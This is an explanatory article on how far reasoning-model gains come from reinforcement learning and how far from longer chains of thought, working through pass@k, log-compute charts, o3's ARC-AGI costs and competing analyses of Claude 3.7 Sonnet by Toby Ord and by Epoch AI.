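# How much of reasoning-model progress comes from reinforcement learning and how much from longer thinking

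## What reinforcement learning and longer thinking each change

A reasoning model is a large language model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to write out its working before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's scores rose both with more RL during training and with more time spent thinking about each question. The developer pays for training once, while longer thinking adds to the cost of every question. A new reasoning model has usually had more RL and thinks for longer than the model before it, so it is impossible to tell from its scores alone which of the two produced the improvement.

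### From base model to reasoning model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several such models on 500 maths questions and found that the pretrained DeepSeek model was the least likely to answer when given only the question. It did better when the question was placed in a template that set up a conversation.

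The base model is whichever model the RL for reasoning starts from. DeepSeek started one of its reasoning models directly from the pretrained model. Other developers first train the model for conversation, as *Tulu 3* (2024) did. *Tulu 3* also introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the kind of training discussed here. Earlier RL for chatbots usually scored answers with a second model that imitated human preferences. RL with verifiable rewards replaces that model with a mechanical check, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests.

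Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure in unusual detail for a model they call DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw 32 questions and have the current model write 16 answers to each. Every answer begins with a chain of thought, the intermediate text the model writes while working on the problem.
2. Check the final answers. A correct one earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (A further reward covers formatting.)
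3. Compare each answer with its 15 siblings. Answer i gets an "advantage" A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the 16 rewards for that question.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less so.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, ignoring the formatting reward. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. So the base model must already be able to produce a correct answer sometimes, as Liu and colleagues point out.

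The model keeps whatever working habits tend to precede correct answers, because this scheme does not grade the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million sampled answers. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when the current one fails. Guo and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in R1-Zero's output during training.

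These habits were at least partly present before RL, however. Liu and colleagues found "Aha" and "wait" in the answers of DeepSeek's pretrained model, and found that R1-Zero's answers containing self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Researchers disagree about how far RL adds abilities rather than making existing ones more reliable, and the disagreement centers on what base models can do when sampled many times.

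### Why chains of thought lengthen

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as its accuracy rose, though the reward did not depend on length. The obvious explanation is that checking and backtracking lead to more correct answers on hard problems, so RL reinforces them, and the average chain grows because they take tokens. *Re²* (2026) reports this pattern for a standard RL method, with growth coming from more self-reflection, error correction and changes of strategy. But the wrong chains in that experiment were noticeably longer than the right ones, because many of them were attempts to patch a bad start, so added length can reflect trouble as well as useful work.

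Some of the growth in reasoning length seems to be spillover from training on hard problems. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked words like "however" and "wait" during RL and found that they became more common both on hard problems and on problems the model already solved every time. Its explanation is that practice on hard problems makes the model more likely to use such words everywhere, and each one tends to lead to more reasoning whether or not the problem needs it.

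Some of the increase in answer length is also an artefact of the training objective. A widely used version divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a 1,000-token one, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues removed the division and retrained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. Length still rose along with reward, but it stopped climbing once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers were substantially shorter. This looks like good evidence that the lengthening is only partly an artefact, though we can't infer the proportions in a frontier system from one small model.

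RL does not always lengthen answers. The model in *Logic-RL* (2025) improved while its answers got slightly shorter, and in *LORE* (2025) answers shortened during RL on judging the relevance of search results, a task with little to work through. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), rewarding length directly made answers longer and, in most variants, worse. Extra tokens help when the model has learned to use them well, and they are more useful in mathematics and coding than in judging search relevance.

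Developers and users can also control how long a model thinks. A token budget caps the number of tokens the model may write on a problem. This cap can limit a model even during training: when Guo and colleagues doubled R1-Zero's ceiling from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, both accuracy and answer length jumped. An effort setting is a softer control that lets them request more or less thinking without fixing a number of tokens. OpenAI ran most of its o1 evaluations at the setting with the most thinking. *L1* (2025) trained a model to follow a length limit written in the prompt. Once a model is trained, all of these controls can change how much it writes without further training.

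The cost shows up as inference compute, the computation spent each time the model answers. It is roughly proportional to the number of tokens written, since the model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each one. (The approximation gets worse for very long texts.)

### One attempt and many

Reasoning models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Evaluators measure it more precisely by averaging over repeated attempts, and Guo and colleagues used 64 per AIME question.

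Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Repeated attempts make a model much more likely to solve problems of medium difficulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten attempts, the chance of solving the second problem at least once rises to about 84%. For the third, it is only about 5% with ten attempts and 39% with a hundred.

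For a whole benchmark, one has to apply the formula to each problem and then average the results. Applying it to the average score gives the wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of solving each of half the problems on any attempt, and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 25%, and applying the formula to that would give a pass@10 of 94%. The true figure is about 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the problems it can't solve.

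Because p has to be estimated from a limited number of attempts, putting the estimate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. The curve bends downwards, so errors in the estimate do not cancel. Chen and colleagues therefore generate n attempts per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 successes in 200 attempts give a pass@1 of about 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94.

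Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is right. Using that answer requires someone to recognise it, which is easy if there are tests to run and may be hard otherwise. Scores below are pass@1 unless stated otherwise.

### A score with two inputs

S(R, T) is a model's score on a benchmark, where R is the compute spent on RL training and T is the average number of tokens the model writes per answer, including its chain of thought. Pretraining and everything else that might affect the score, such as the quality of the training problems, stay fixed. T covers a single attempt, so k attempts at a problem use about kT tokens.

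A base model that has had no RL for reasoning and writes T₀ tokens scores S(0, T₀). The reasoning model made from it scores S(R₁, T₁), usually with T₁ well above T₀. The headline gain is

S(R₁, T₁) − S(0, T₀),

and both inputs have moved. On the 2024 AIME, for example, OpenAI reported a pass@1 of 9.3% for GPT-4o, its earlier model without reasoning training, and 74.4% for o1. The 65 points between them include whatever the RL did for o1 at any given length, and also whatever the extra length did. (They may include other differences between the two models too, because OpenAI doesn't say that o1 started from GPT-4o.) To separate the parts one would want an intermediate figure such as S(R₁, T₀), the score of the reasoning model when it writes no more than the base model did. Developers' announcements seldom give one.

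During R1-Zero's training, the amount of reinforcement learning and the length of thinking increased together. More training made the answers longer, and doubling the length limit then let them grow further. A graph of accuracy against training steps for such a run combines the effects of both, so the whole rise can't be attributed to what RL achieves at a fixed length.

### Who pays for which

Let F be the one-off cost of the RL training, N the number of answers the model ever gives and c the cost of a token. The average cost per answer is then

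F / N + cT.

The first term shrinks as usage grows, but the second does not. Guo and colleagues put the training of R1-Zero at 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Spread over a billion answers, that would be about a fiftieth of a cent each.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, illustrates the difference in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). The first reasoning models needed so little RL, compared with their pretraining, that training them cost about 1.01 times as much as training their base models. But most of their headline scores needed about 30 times as many tokens. A developer that had been spending 100 units on training and 100 on serving customers would now spend 101 on training and 3,000 on serving the same number of questions at the new level of performance. Ord adds that leading developers were already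 spending more on serving than on training, which makes the imbalance worse. In an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he notes that developers can't make up such costs by serving more customers.

These are round numbers. Developers rarely publish their RL compute, so the 1.01 is an informed guess, and it applies only to the first generation, since RL budgets have grown a great deal since. The 30 has better support. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a combined factor of 20 to 60. However, Ord worked from Epoch AI's data, so this isn't independent confirmation. The average bill should also rise by less than the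 bill for the hardest work, because users can choose a lower setting for easy questions and R1 itself writes less on simple problems.

RL training consists largely of sampling chains of thought, so a model that writes longer chains needs more compute for each training step. Some of the extra compute from a larger T is therefore counted in R.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how much of the past gains came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer thinking. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If most of the faster growth came from reinforcement learning, developers paid for it once, and everybody now gets better answers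 at roughly the old running cost. If it came from longer thinking, each further gain makes answers more expensive and slower, and takes more chips to serve.

Serving capacity is already showing signs of strain. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agree that much recent benchmark progress required costlier models, but also find that the price of reaching a given score has been falling by a factor of about five to ten a year. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the improvement since o1 came from larger values of T, and how much further T can grow before money, time or the models themselves limit it.

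## What a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means

Much of the evidence on how much models can gain from longer thinking comes from charts that plot a benchmark score on a linear vertical axis against compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where every equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. OpenAI published two such charts with o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute, and accuracy on the AIME rose in roughly a straight line on both.

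### The price of each further point

A straight line on this chart has the equation

score = a + b log₁₀(C),

where C is compute, a is the score at one unit of compute and b is the slope, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Suppose 100 times the compute lifts a score from 20% to 80%. A factor of 100 is two tenfold steps, so the slope is 60 / 2 = 30. Gaining a further d points multiplies compute by 10^(d/b), so at this slope every ten points cost a factor of about 2.15. At half the slope the factor is about 4.6. If an answer at the 20% level costs $1, the costs run as follows:

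| Score | Cost per answer at slope 30 | Cost per answer at slope 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 | $1 |
| 30% | $2.15 | $4.64 |
| 40% | $4.64 | $21.50 |
| 50% | $10 | $100 |
| 60% | $21.50 | $464 |
| 70% | $46.40 | $2,154 |
| 80% | $100 | $10,000 |

If accuracy rises 30 points with each tenfold increase in spending, the first ten points above a $1 answer add $1.15 to its cost, and the last ten points before $100 add about $54. The gain per extra dollar is b / (C ln 10), where b is the slope and C is the current cost of an answer. This gain is inversely proportional to C, so it falls from about 13 points per dollar at $1 to 0.13 at $100.

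The lower slope is realistic. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a program by Poetiq that gets Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers repeatedly. Accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that people can solve without training, rose from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31, or about 14.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in cost.

Cheaper compute shifts the line to the left. If the price of compute falls to a third, the same money buys about 14 more points at a slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 7 at a slope of 15. Gaining another ten points still requires multiplying spending by the same factor as before. Doubling the slope from 15 to 30 helps much more, cutting the cost of reaching 80% from $10,000 to $100.

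### Why the line has to bend

If extended, the line with slope 30 would pass 100% at 464 times the starting compute and drop below zero at about a fifth of the starting compute. Scores can't go above 100% or below zero, so the straight part must be the middle of an S-curve.

The S shape is expected from a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems. If each problem needs roughly a certain amount of compute before the model can solve it, the score at compute C is the share of problems that need less than C. The curve is steep where many problems need similar amounts of compute and flat where only a few very hard ones remain, so the slope depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model.

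A common formula for such a curve is the logistic,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = u + v log₁₀(C),

where p is the score as a fraction and the left-hand side is the log-odds. A logistic curve that passes through 20% and 80% at compute levels 100 times apart has v ≈ 1.39. On that curve, going from 50% to 60% takes about twice the compute, going from 80% to 90% takes 3.8 times, and going from 90% to 99% takes 54 times.

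Current models are often on the flat part at the top of the curve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles at both its "High" and "Max" effort settings. On ARC-AGI-2, the higher setting raised the score only from 88.3% to 90.4%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these benchmarks, notes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that a model's scores typically level off as it thinks for longer. Levelling off at 40% would be better evidence of a limit in the model than levelling off near 100%, which may only mean that the test has few problems left to solve.

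### Other vertical axes

The same results can look better or worse depending on the scale of the vertical axis. If that axis shows log-odds, the whole logistic curve becomes a straight line, and a rise from 80% to 90% is exactly twice as large as a rise from 50% to 60%.

Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale turns the flat top of the S-curve into a steady decline. In the example above, the error rate near the top halves with every 3.2-fold increase in compute. A rise in score from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, but it is barely visible on a chart of scores. Plotting the error rate on an ordinary scale doesn't help, because it only turns the chart upside down.

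Time horizon changes the picture more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the statistics behind this measure. In one version, the log-odds that a model completes a task of length t are

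α − β log₁₀(t),

where α differs between models and β is the same for all of them. The log-odds are zero at a 50% success rate, so the horizon is h = 10^(α/β). If α rises by v with every tenfold increase in compute, then h is proportional to C^(v/β). This is a power law. If v and β happen to be equal, doubling the compute doubles the length of task the model can do, even though its score on any fixed set of tasks follows the S-curve with its diminishing returns.

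Some evidence suggests that time horizon follows a power law in training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Log horizon rose roughly in a straight line with log training compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't regard the result as decisive. The comparison also doesn't measure returns to longer thinking.

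Equal steps in time horizon are not equally hard, either. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. So a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Whether cost rises "exponentially" with ability therefore depends partly on how ability is measured.

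### Ord's warning about log-x charts

Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) argues that many people misread OpenAI's charts. The horizontal axis on these charts, which Ord calls log-x charts, shows compute on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that steady progress requires exponentially more compute. Readers are more used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the one for Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential progress.

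In computer science, exponentially rising compute often indicates brute force, meaning that a program tries possibilities one after another until something works. Ord asks whether o1 does any better. He compares it with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times per problem and took the best answer. Their curves also look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. OpenAI's inference chart had no numbers on its compute axis, so outsiders could not compare how much compute the two approaches used. Ord guesses that o1 beats brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but he finds little support for this in the published data.

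This seems right about the shape of the curves. The chance of at least one success in many attempts, averaged over problems of varying difficulty, can also follow an S-curve. But two methods with the same slope can need vastly different amounts of compute to reach a given score. Brute-force sampling also achieves its plotted scores only if something can pick out the correct answer from thousands of wrong ones, whereas o1's pass@1 scores need no such help. So o1 could be much more useful than repeated sampling even if the lines on the two charts looked identical.

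Ord would be more impressed by a steeper slope or a higher plateau. He gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice. The compute required still rises exponentially, but the exponent is half as large, which doubles the slope. He also cites a METR chart of performance on machine-learning research tasks under different time limits, where the human curve is steeper than the curve of any language model tested. He asks developers to plot their models alongside brute force and human performance, and to test old and new models at overlapping levels of compute.

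### What the o3 preview cost

Ord's main example of a misread chart involves o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI showed a preview of o3 in December 2024, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its results on 100 unpublished puzzles from the original ARC-AGI. The preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The best o1 result on the chart was 32%, so many people concluded that AI had made a huge leap in three months.

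Ord points out that the chart never shows the two models at the same cost. The cheaper o3 run used more than 10 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and the more expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also trained this preview version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Ord thinks o3 was probably better than o1 at a given cost, but that the chart is only weak evidence for this. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% on the same benchmark at low compute and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

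ARC Prize has revised its estimate of the price per task more than once. Ord's figure of about $3,000 matches the first estimate. In spring 2025, ARC Prize raised the estimate to possibly $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The current figures, based on o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, are $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one. ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 per task, so the larger run cost about 900 times as much as a person, close to the factor of 1,000 in Ord's essay.

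Between the two o3 runs, cost rose about 175-fold and the score rose 11.8 points, a slope of only 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost. The slope is low partly because the scores are high on the S-curve, where it flattens. If the curve is logistic and tops out at 100%, these results imply a slope of about 9 points at its midpoint, which is still shallow.

The token counts also show that the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer thinking. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens over 600 samples and the larger one used 5.7 billion over 102,400, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in each case. The comparison with repeated sampling therefore fits the last 12 points quite well, but the first 76 much less well. ARC Prize argued that the result was more than brute force, since no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to these scores.

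Ord estimated that the larger run's performance would become affordable in about five years, which was too pessimistic. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64 per task and Gemini 3 Flash at 84.7% for $0.17, though the paper suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro's saving came mainly from running fewer attempts in parallel.

### Whether such gains are worth paying for

Scaling can be a good investment even when the compute it needs rises exponentially. Pretraining also had very poor returns on compute, as Ord explains in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. In OpenAI's 2020 study of pretraining, halving the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) took about a million times as much compute. Developers kept scaling because they could still afford to spend far more and expected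 enormous benefits.

The precedent only partly carries over to longer thinking, because that cost comes back with each question. (Larger models also cost more per token, so pretraining was never a purely one-off expense.)

A few extra points can still be worth a lot. In the table above, going from 70% to 80% at slope 30 adds about $54 per question and solves one more question in ten, so each additional solution costs about $540. That is far too much to pay for a homework answer, but it is a low price for fixing a serious software fault. Ord accepts that financial returns may grow much faster than benchmark scores.

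Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, makes the stronger claim in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that more compute would have brought in revenue even faster. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to over $20 billion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* notes that the company was still spending more than it earned.

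Ben West put this argument to Ord in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord accepted the figures but did not accept that compute caused the revenue. If it did, revenue would have to be almost exactly proportional to compute (an exponent very close to 1), and remain so while OpenAI moved from scaling pretraining to scaling RL and inference. He found that implausible because revenue depends on competitors, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, or that the company set its prices so that revenue kept pace with investment. He also doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

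Three years of data can't show whether more compute caused the revenue growth or the reverse, and Friar herself describes a cycle in which revenue pays for the next round of compute. Even if she is right that compute was the bottleneck, the extra capacity may mostly have served more customers. Revenue could then grow in proportion to compute without any customer paying more for a longer chain of thought.

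## Splitting the first jump, from base model to reasoning model

Two analyses have tried to estimate the missing intermediate figure, S(R₁, T₀), or something close to it, for a pair of Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has an "extended thinking" mode that users can turn on or off, so the same trained model can answer with a short chain of thought or a long one. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* confirms that the company trained this mode with RL. Epoch AI ran the model without extended thinking and with three token budgets, and recorded how many tokens it wrote on average. It also ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recorded its average.

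Epoch AI researchers Anson Ho and Arden Berg concluded in August 2025 that RL and longer thinking had contributed about equally to the improvement. In October, Ord used the same data and attributed 63% to 92% of the improvement to longer thinking.

Both analyses use three benchmarks. MATH level 5 has problems from high-school maths competitions, GPQA Diamond has PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME has problems written to resemble the AIME.

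### Compute-equivalent gain

Ho and Berg set out to measure how much the invention of reasoning models was worth. Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without reasoning training. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Collect the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-curve of score against compute.
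2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 and GPT-4o.
3. Find where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute at that point.
4. Divide this by the compute that went into the ordinary model.

Suppose a model family's scores follow a logistic curve that rises from 20% to 80% as pretraining compute grows 100-fold. The curve reaches 50% after the first tenfold increase. If an ordinary model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 80%, the ordinary model would need another tenfold increase in pretraining compute to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10.

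For o1 on GPQA Diamond, the method gives a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Estimates across the OpenAI and Anthropic models range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so the gain was very large for the added compute. Ho and Berg think the move to reasoning models was plausibly a bigger advance on these benchmarks than the Transformer, the network design that modern language models use.

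They acknowledge that the numbers are rough. OpenAI hasn't said which model each reasoning model started from, and o3 may well have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The fitted curve is also too steep, because newer models in a family benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so part of the apparent return to compute comes from better methods. This makes the estimated compute-equivalent gain too low. For very large gains, there may not be enough text to do the pretraining run in the comparison.

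Ho and Berg use Claude models to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. They count the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off as the contribution of reasoning training. They then divide the gain with extended thinking on by this figure to get the contribution of longer thinking. The two contributions are roughly equal. Since they multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

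Ho and Berg point out that this result depends on how much thinking the tester allows. Larger token budgets tend to raise the total gain, and all of the increase counts as gain from longer thinking.

### The RL boost and the inference boost

Ord often hears the argument that RL must have made reasoning models smarter without much extra computation, because they beat their base models at maths and science even with thinking turned off. He objects that 3.7 Sonnet still works through problems in its visible answer in that mode, which is why it writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet.

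He therefore compares the models by the number of tokens they actually write. For each benchmark he plots 3.7 Sonnet's score against the logarithm of its average output and draws a straight line through the points. He then places 3.5 Sonnet on the same chart, where it falls a little below the line. The height of the line directly above it is an estimate of what 3.7 Sonnet would score with equally short answers. In the notation used earlier,

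RL boost = S(R₁, T₀) − S(0, T₀),

inference boost = S(R₁, T₁) − S(R₁, T₀).

The RL boost is the vertical gap between the older model and the line. The inference boost is the remaining increase along the line, up to 3.7 Sonnet's best score.

| Benchmark | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | RL boost | Inference boost | Share from inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 57% | 91% | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
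| GPQA Diamond | 55% | 79% | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 58% | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The scores come from Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* and *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* pages and agree with Ord's totals to within a point.

Reaching the top score takes about 30 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet wrote on MATH level 5, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Users' bills rise almost in proportion. According to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking, the same price as for its predecessors, and counted thinking tokens as output.

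In Ord's account, RL taught the model to make good use of a chain of thought 30 times as long, and without that training the extra tokens might have achieved little. But he claims that most of the benefit comes only when someone pays for those tokens.

### Why the same data gave different splits

Most of the disagreement comes from the extra tokens that 3.7 Sonnet writes with extended thinking off. Ho and Berg count the effect of these tokens toward training, while Ord counts it toward inference.

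We can estimate the size of the effect from Ord's line for MATH level 5, which rises 28 points over a 30-fold increase in tokens, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. At that slope, writing two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Adding the RL boost of 6 points gives a gain of 12 to 15 points from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off. Crediting that whole gain to training would attribute around 40% of the 34-point improvement to training, compared with Ord's figure of 18%.

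The same estimate for the other benchmarks gives training about a third of the gain on OTIS Mock AIME and a little over half on GPQA Diamond. The average over all three is not far from Ho and Berg's even split. (These are reconstructions from Ord's lines and not measured scores, but they suggest that the two analyses agree about the data.)

The two analyses also use different units. Ord splits the gain in percentage points, while Ho and Berg split it in multiples of compute on an S-curve, which is the same as using log-odds if the curve is logistic. Converting Ord's figures to log-odds makes the share of the gain from inference about 88% on MATH level 5, 67% on GPQA Diamond and 84% on OTIS Mock AIME. So the choice of unit affects the split much less than how each analysis treats the extra tokens.

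Ord's treatment is better for the question of who pays, because a token in the visible answer costs as much and takes as long to produce as one in the thinking section. Ho and Berg listed the longer answers among the reasons to distrust their split but didn't correct for them. Their even split is still a fair answer to the more practical question of how much a user's results improve after switching to the new model with extended thinking off.

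Both analyses add the training first and the longer thinking second, and the shares could look different the other way round.

### How solid the numbers are

The weakest point in Ord's calculation is the intermediate score. Nobody measured 3.7 Sonnet writing as little as 3.5 Sonnet, because even its shortest setting produced at least twice as many tokens, so Ord estimates the score by extending the line to the left. The extension is short, but the RL boosts are small too, so a modest error could change them a lot. If the true score of a very brief 3.7 Sonnet on MATH level 5 were 5 points above the line, the RL boost would nearly double to 11 points, though inference would still account for two thirds of the total.

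The problem is worst on OTIS Mock AIME, where the older model scored only 8%. That is near the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a straight line tends to run too low. Suppose the line is accurate at 2.5 times and 30 times the older model's tokens, and a logistic curve joins those two points. Extended back to the older model's length, the curve gives about 16%, against 12% on the straight line. The RL boost is then 8 points instead of 4, and the share from inference falls from 92% to about 84%. Ord tried several S-curves and reports that the RL boost stayed substantially smaller than the inference boost with all of them. The 92% is a rough estimate, but inference still looks like the larger boost on this benchmark.

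A more serious doubt is whether 3.7 Sonnet started from 3.5 Sonnet, since Anthropic has not said that it did. Ho and Berg inferred it from the company's announcement, which described 3.7 Sonnet in standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". They call this "reading some tea leaves", and Ord later described 3.7 Sonnet as only "likely derived from" 3.5 Sonnet.

The training data give some reason to think that more than RL changed. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a training data cutoff of April 2024 for 3.5 Sonnet and November 2024 for 3.7 Sonnet. The page doesn't distinguish the June and October versions of 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. If the dates are right, though, 3.7 Sonnet's training data included some text that its predecessor's didn't. Anthropic could have trained the old model further on newer text or pretrained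 a new one, and either could have raised the scores without any RL for reasoning.

Ord argues that this would only strengthen his conclusion. If the starting point was a better model than 3.5 Sonnet, some of the gap he calls the RL boost came from those other improvements, and RL contributed even less. This is right if the unreleased starting model wrote answers of about the same length as 3.5 Sonnet. If it already wrote longer ones, the comparison should begin further to the right on the chart, and the inference boost would shrink too, so the share from inference could rise or fall.

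This evidence is also narrow, covering three benchmarks and one pair of models. Ho and Berg chose these benchmarks because they had the most data for them, and reasoning helps a good deal on all three. In their wider survey of Epoch AI's benchmarks, about 10% showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The gains were barely visible in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. In such cases there is little gain to split between reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

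Software is a bigger omission, because neither analysis splits the gains on coding tasks. According to Epoch AI, 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% on the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot, up from 52% for the older model, and its time horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour, up from 20 minutes. Anthropic says it optimised its reasoning models "somewhat less" for competition problems in maths and computer science and more for the tasks businesses bring. Two of the three benchmarks are competition maths, so they test the model on problems that Anthropic prioritised less. RL focused on such problems might have produced a larger boost at the same length, or longer chains of thought that still improved the answers.

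Ord would like to see the analysis extended to other companies' models. His method needs less data than Ho and Berg's, which requires fitting a curve of score against pretraining compute. Ho and Berg had to leave out the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families because each had too few models to fit that curve. Ord's calculation needs only a reasoning model, the model it came from, and scores with token counts for both. When the models' parameters are public, researchers can also know for certain which model the reasoning model started from.

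The base model also has to be free of earlier reasoning training. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the output of an early version of R1, which DeepSeek had built on an older model. Comparing V3 with R1 would understate what RL contributed, because V3's score already includes some of the benefit. A cleaner experiment would use a base model from before any such training and make the reasoning model answer at the base model's length, instead of extrapolating its score at that length.

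### The views Ord was arguing against

Ord says he did the analysis because two people disputed his earlier claim that RL mostly works by making longer chains of thought useful. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You of Epoch AI argued that the rise in tokens was a one-off, and that further gains would come from scaling up RL. Ord considers his results clear evidence against both views.

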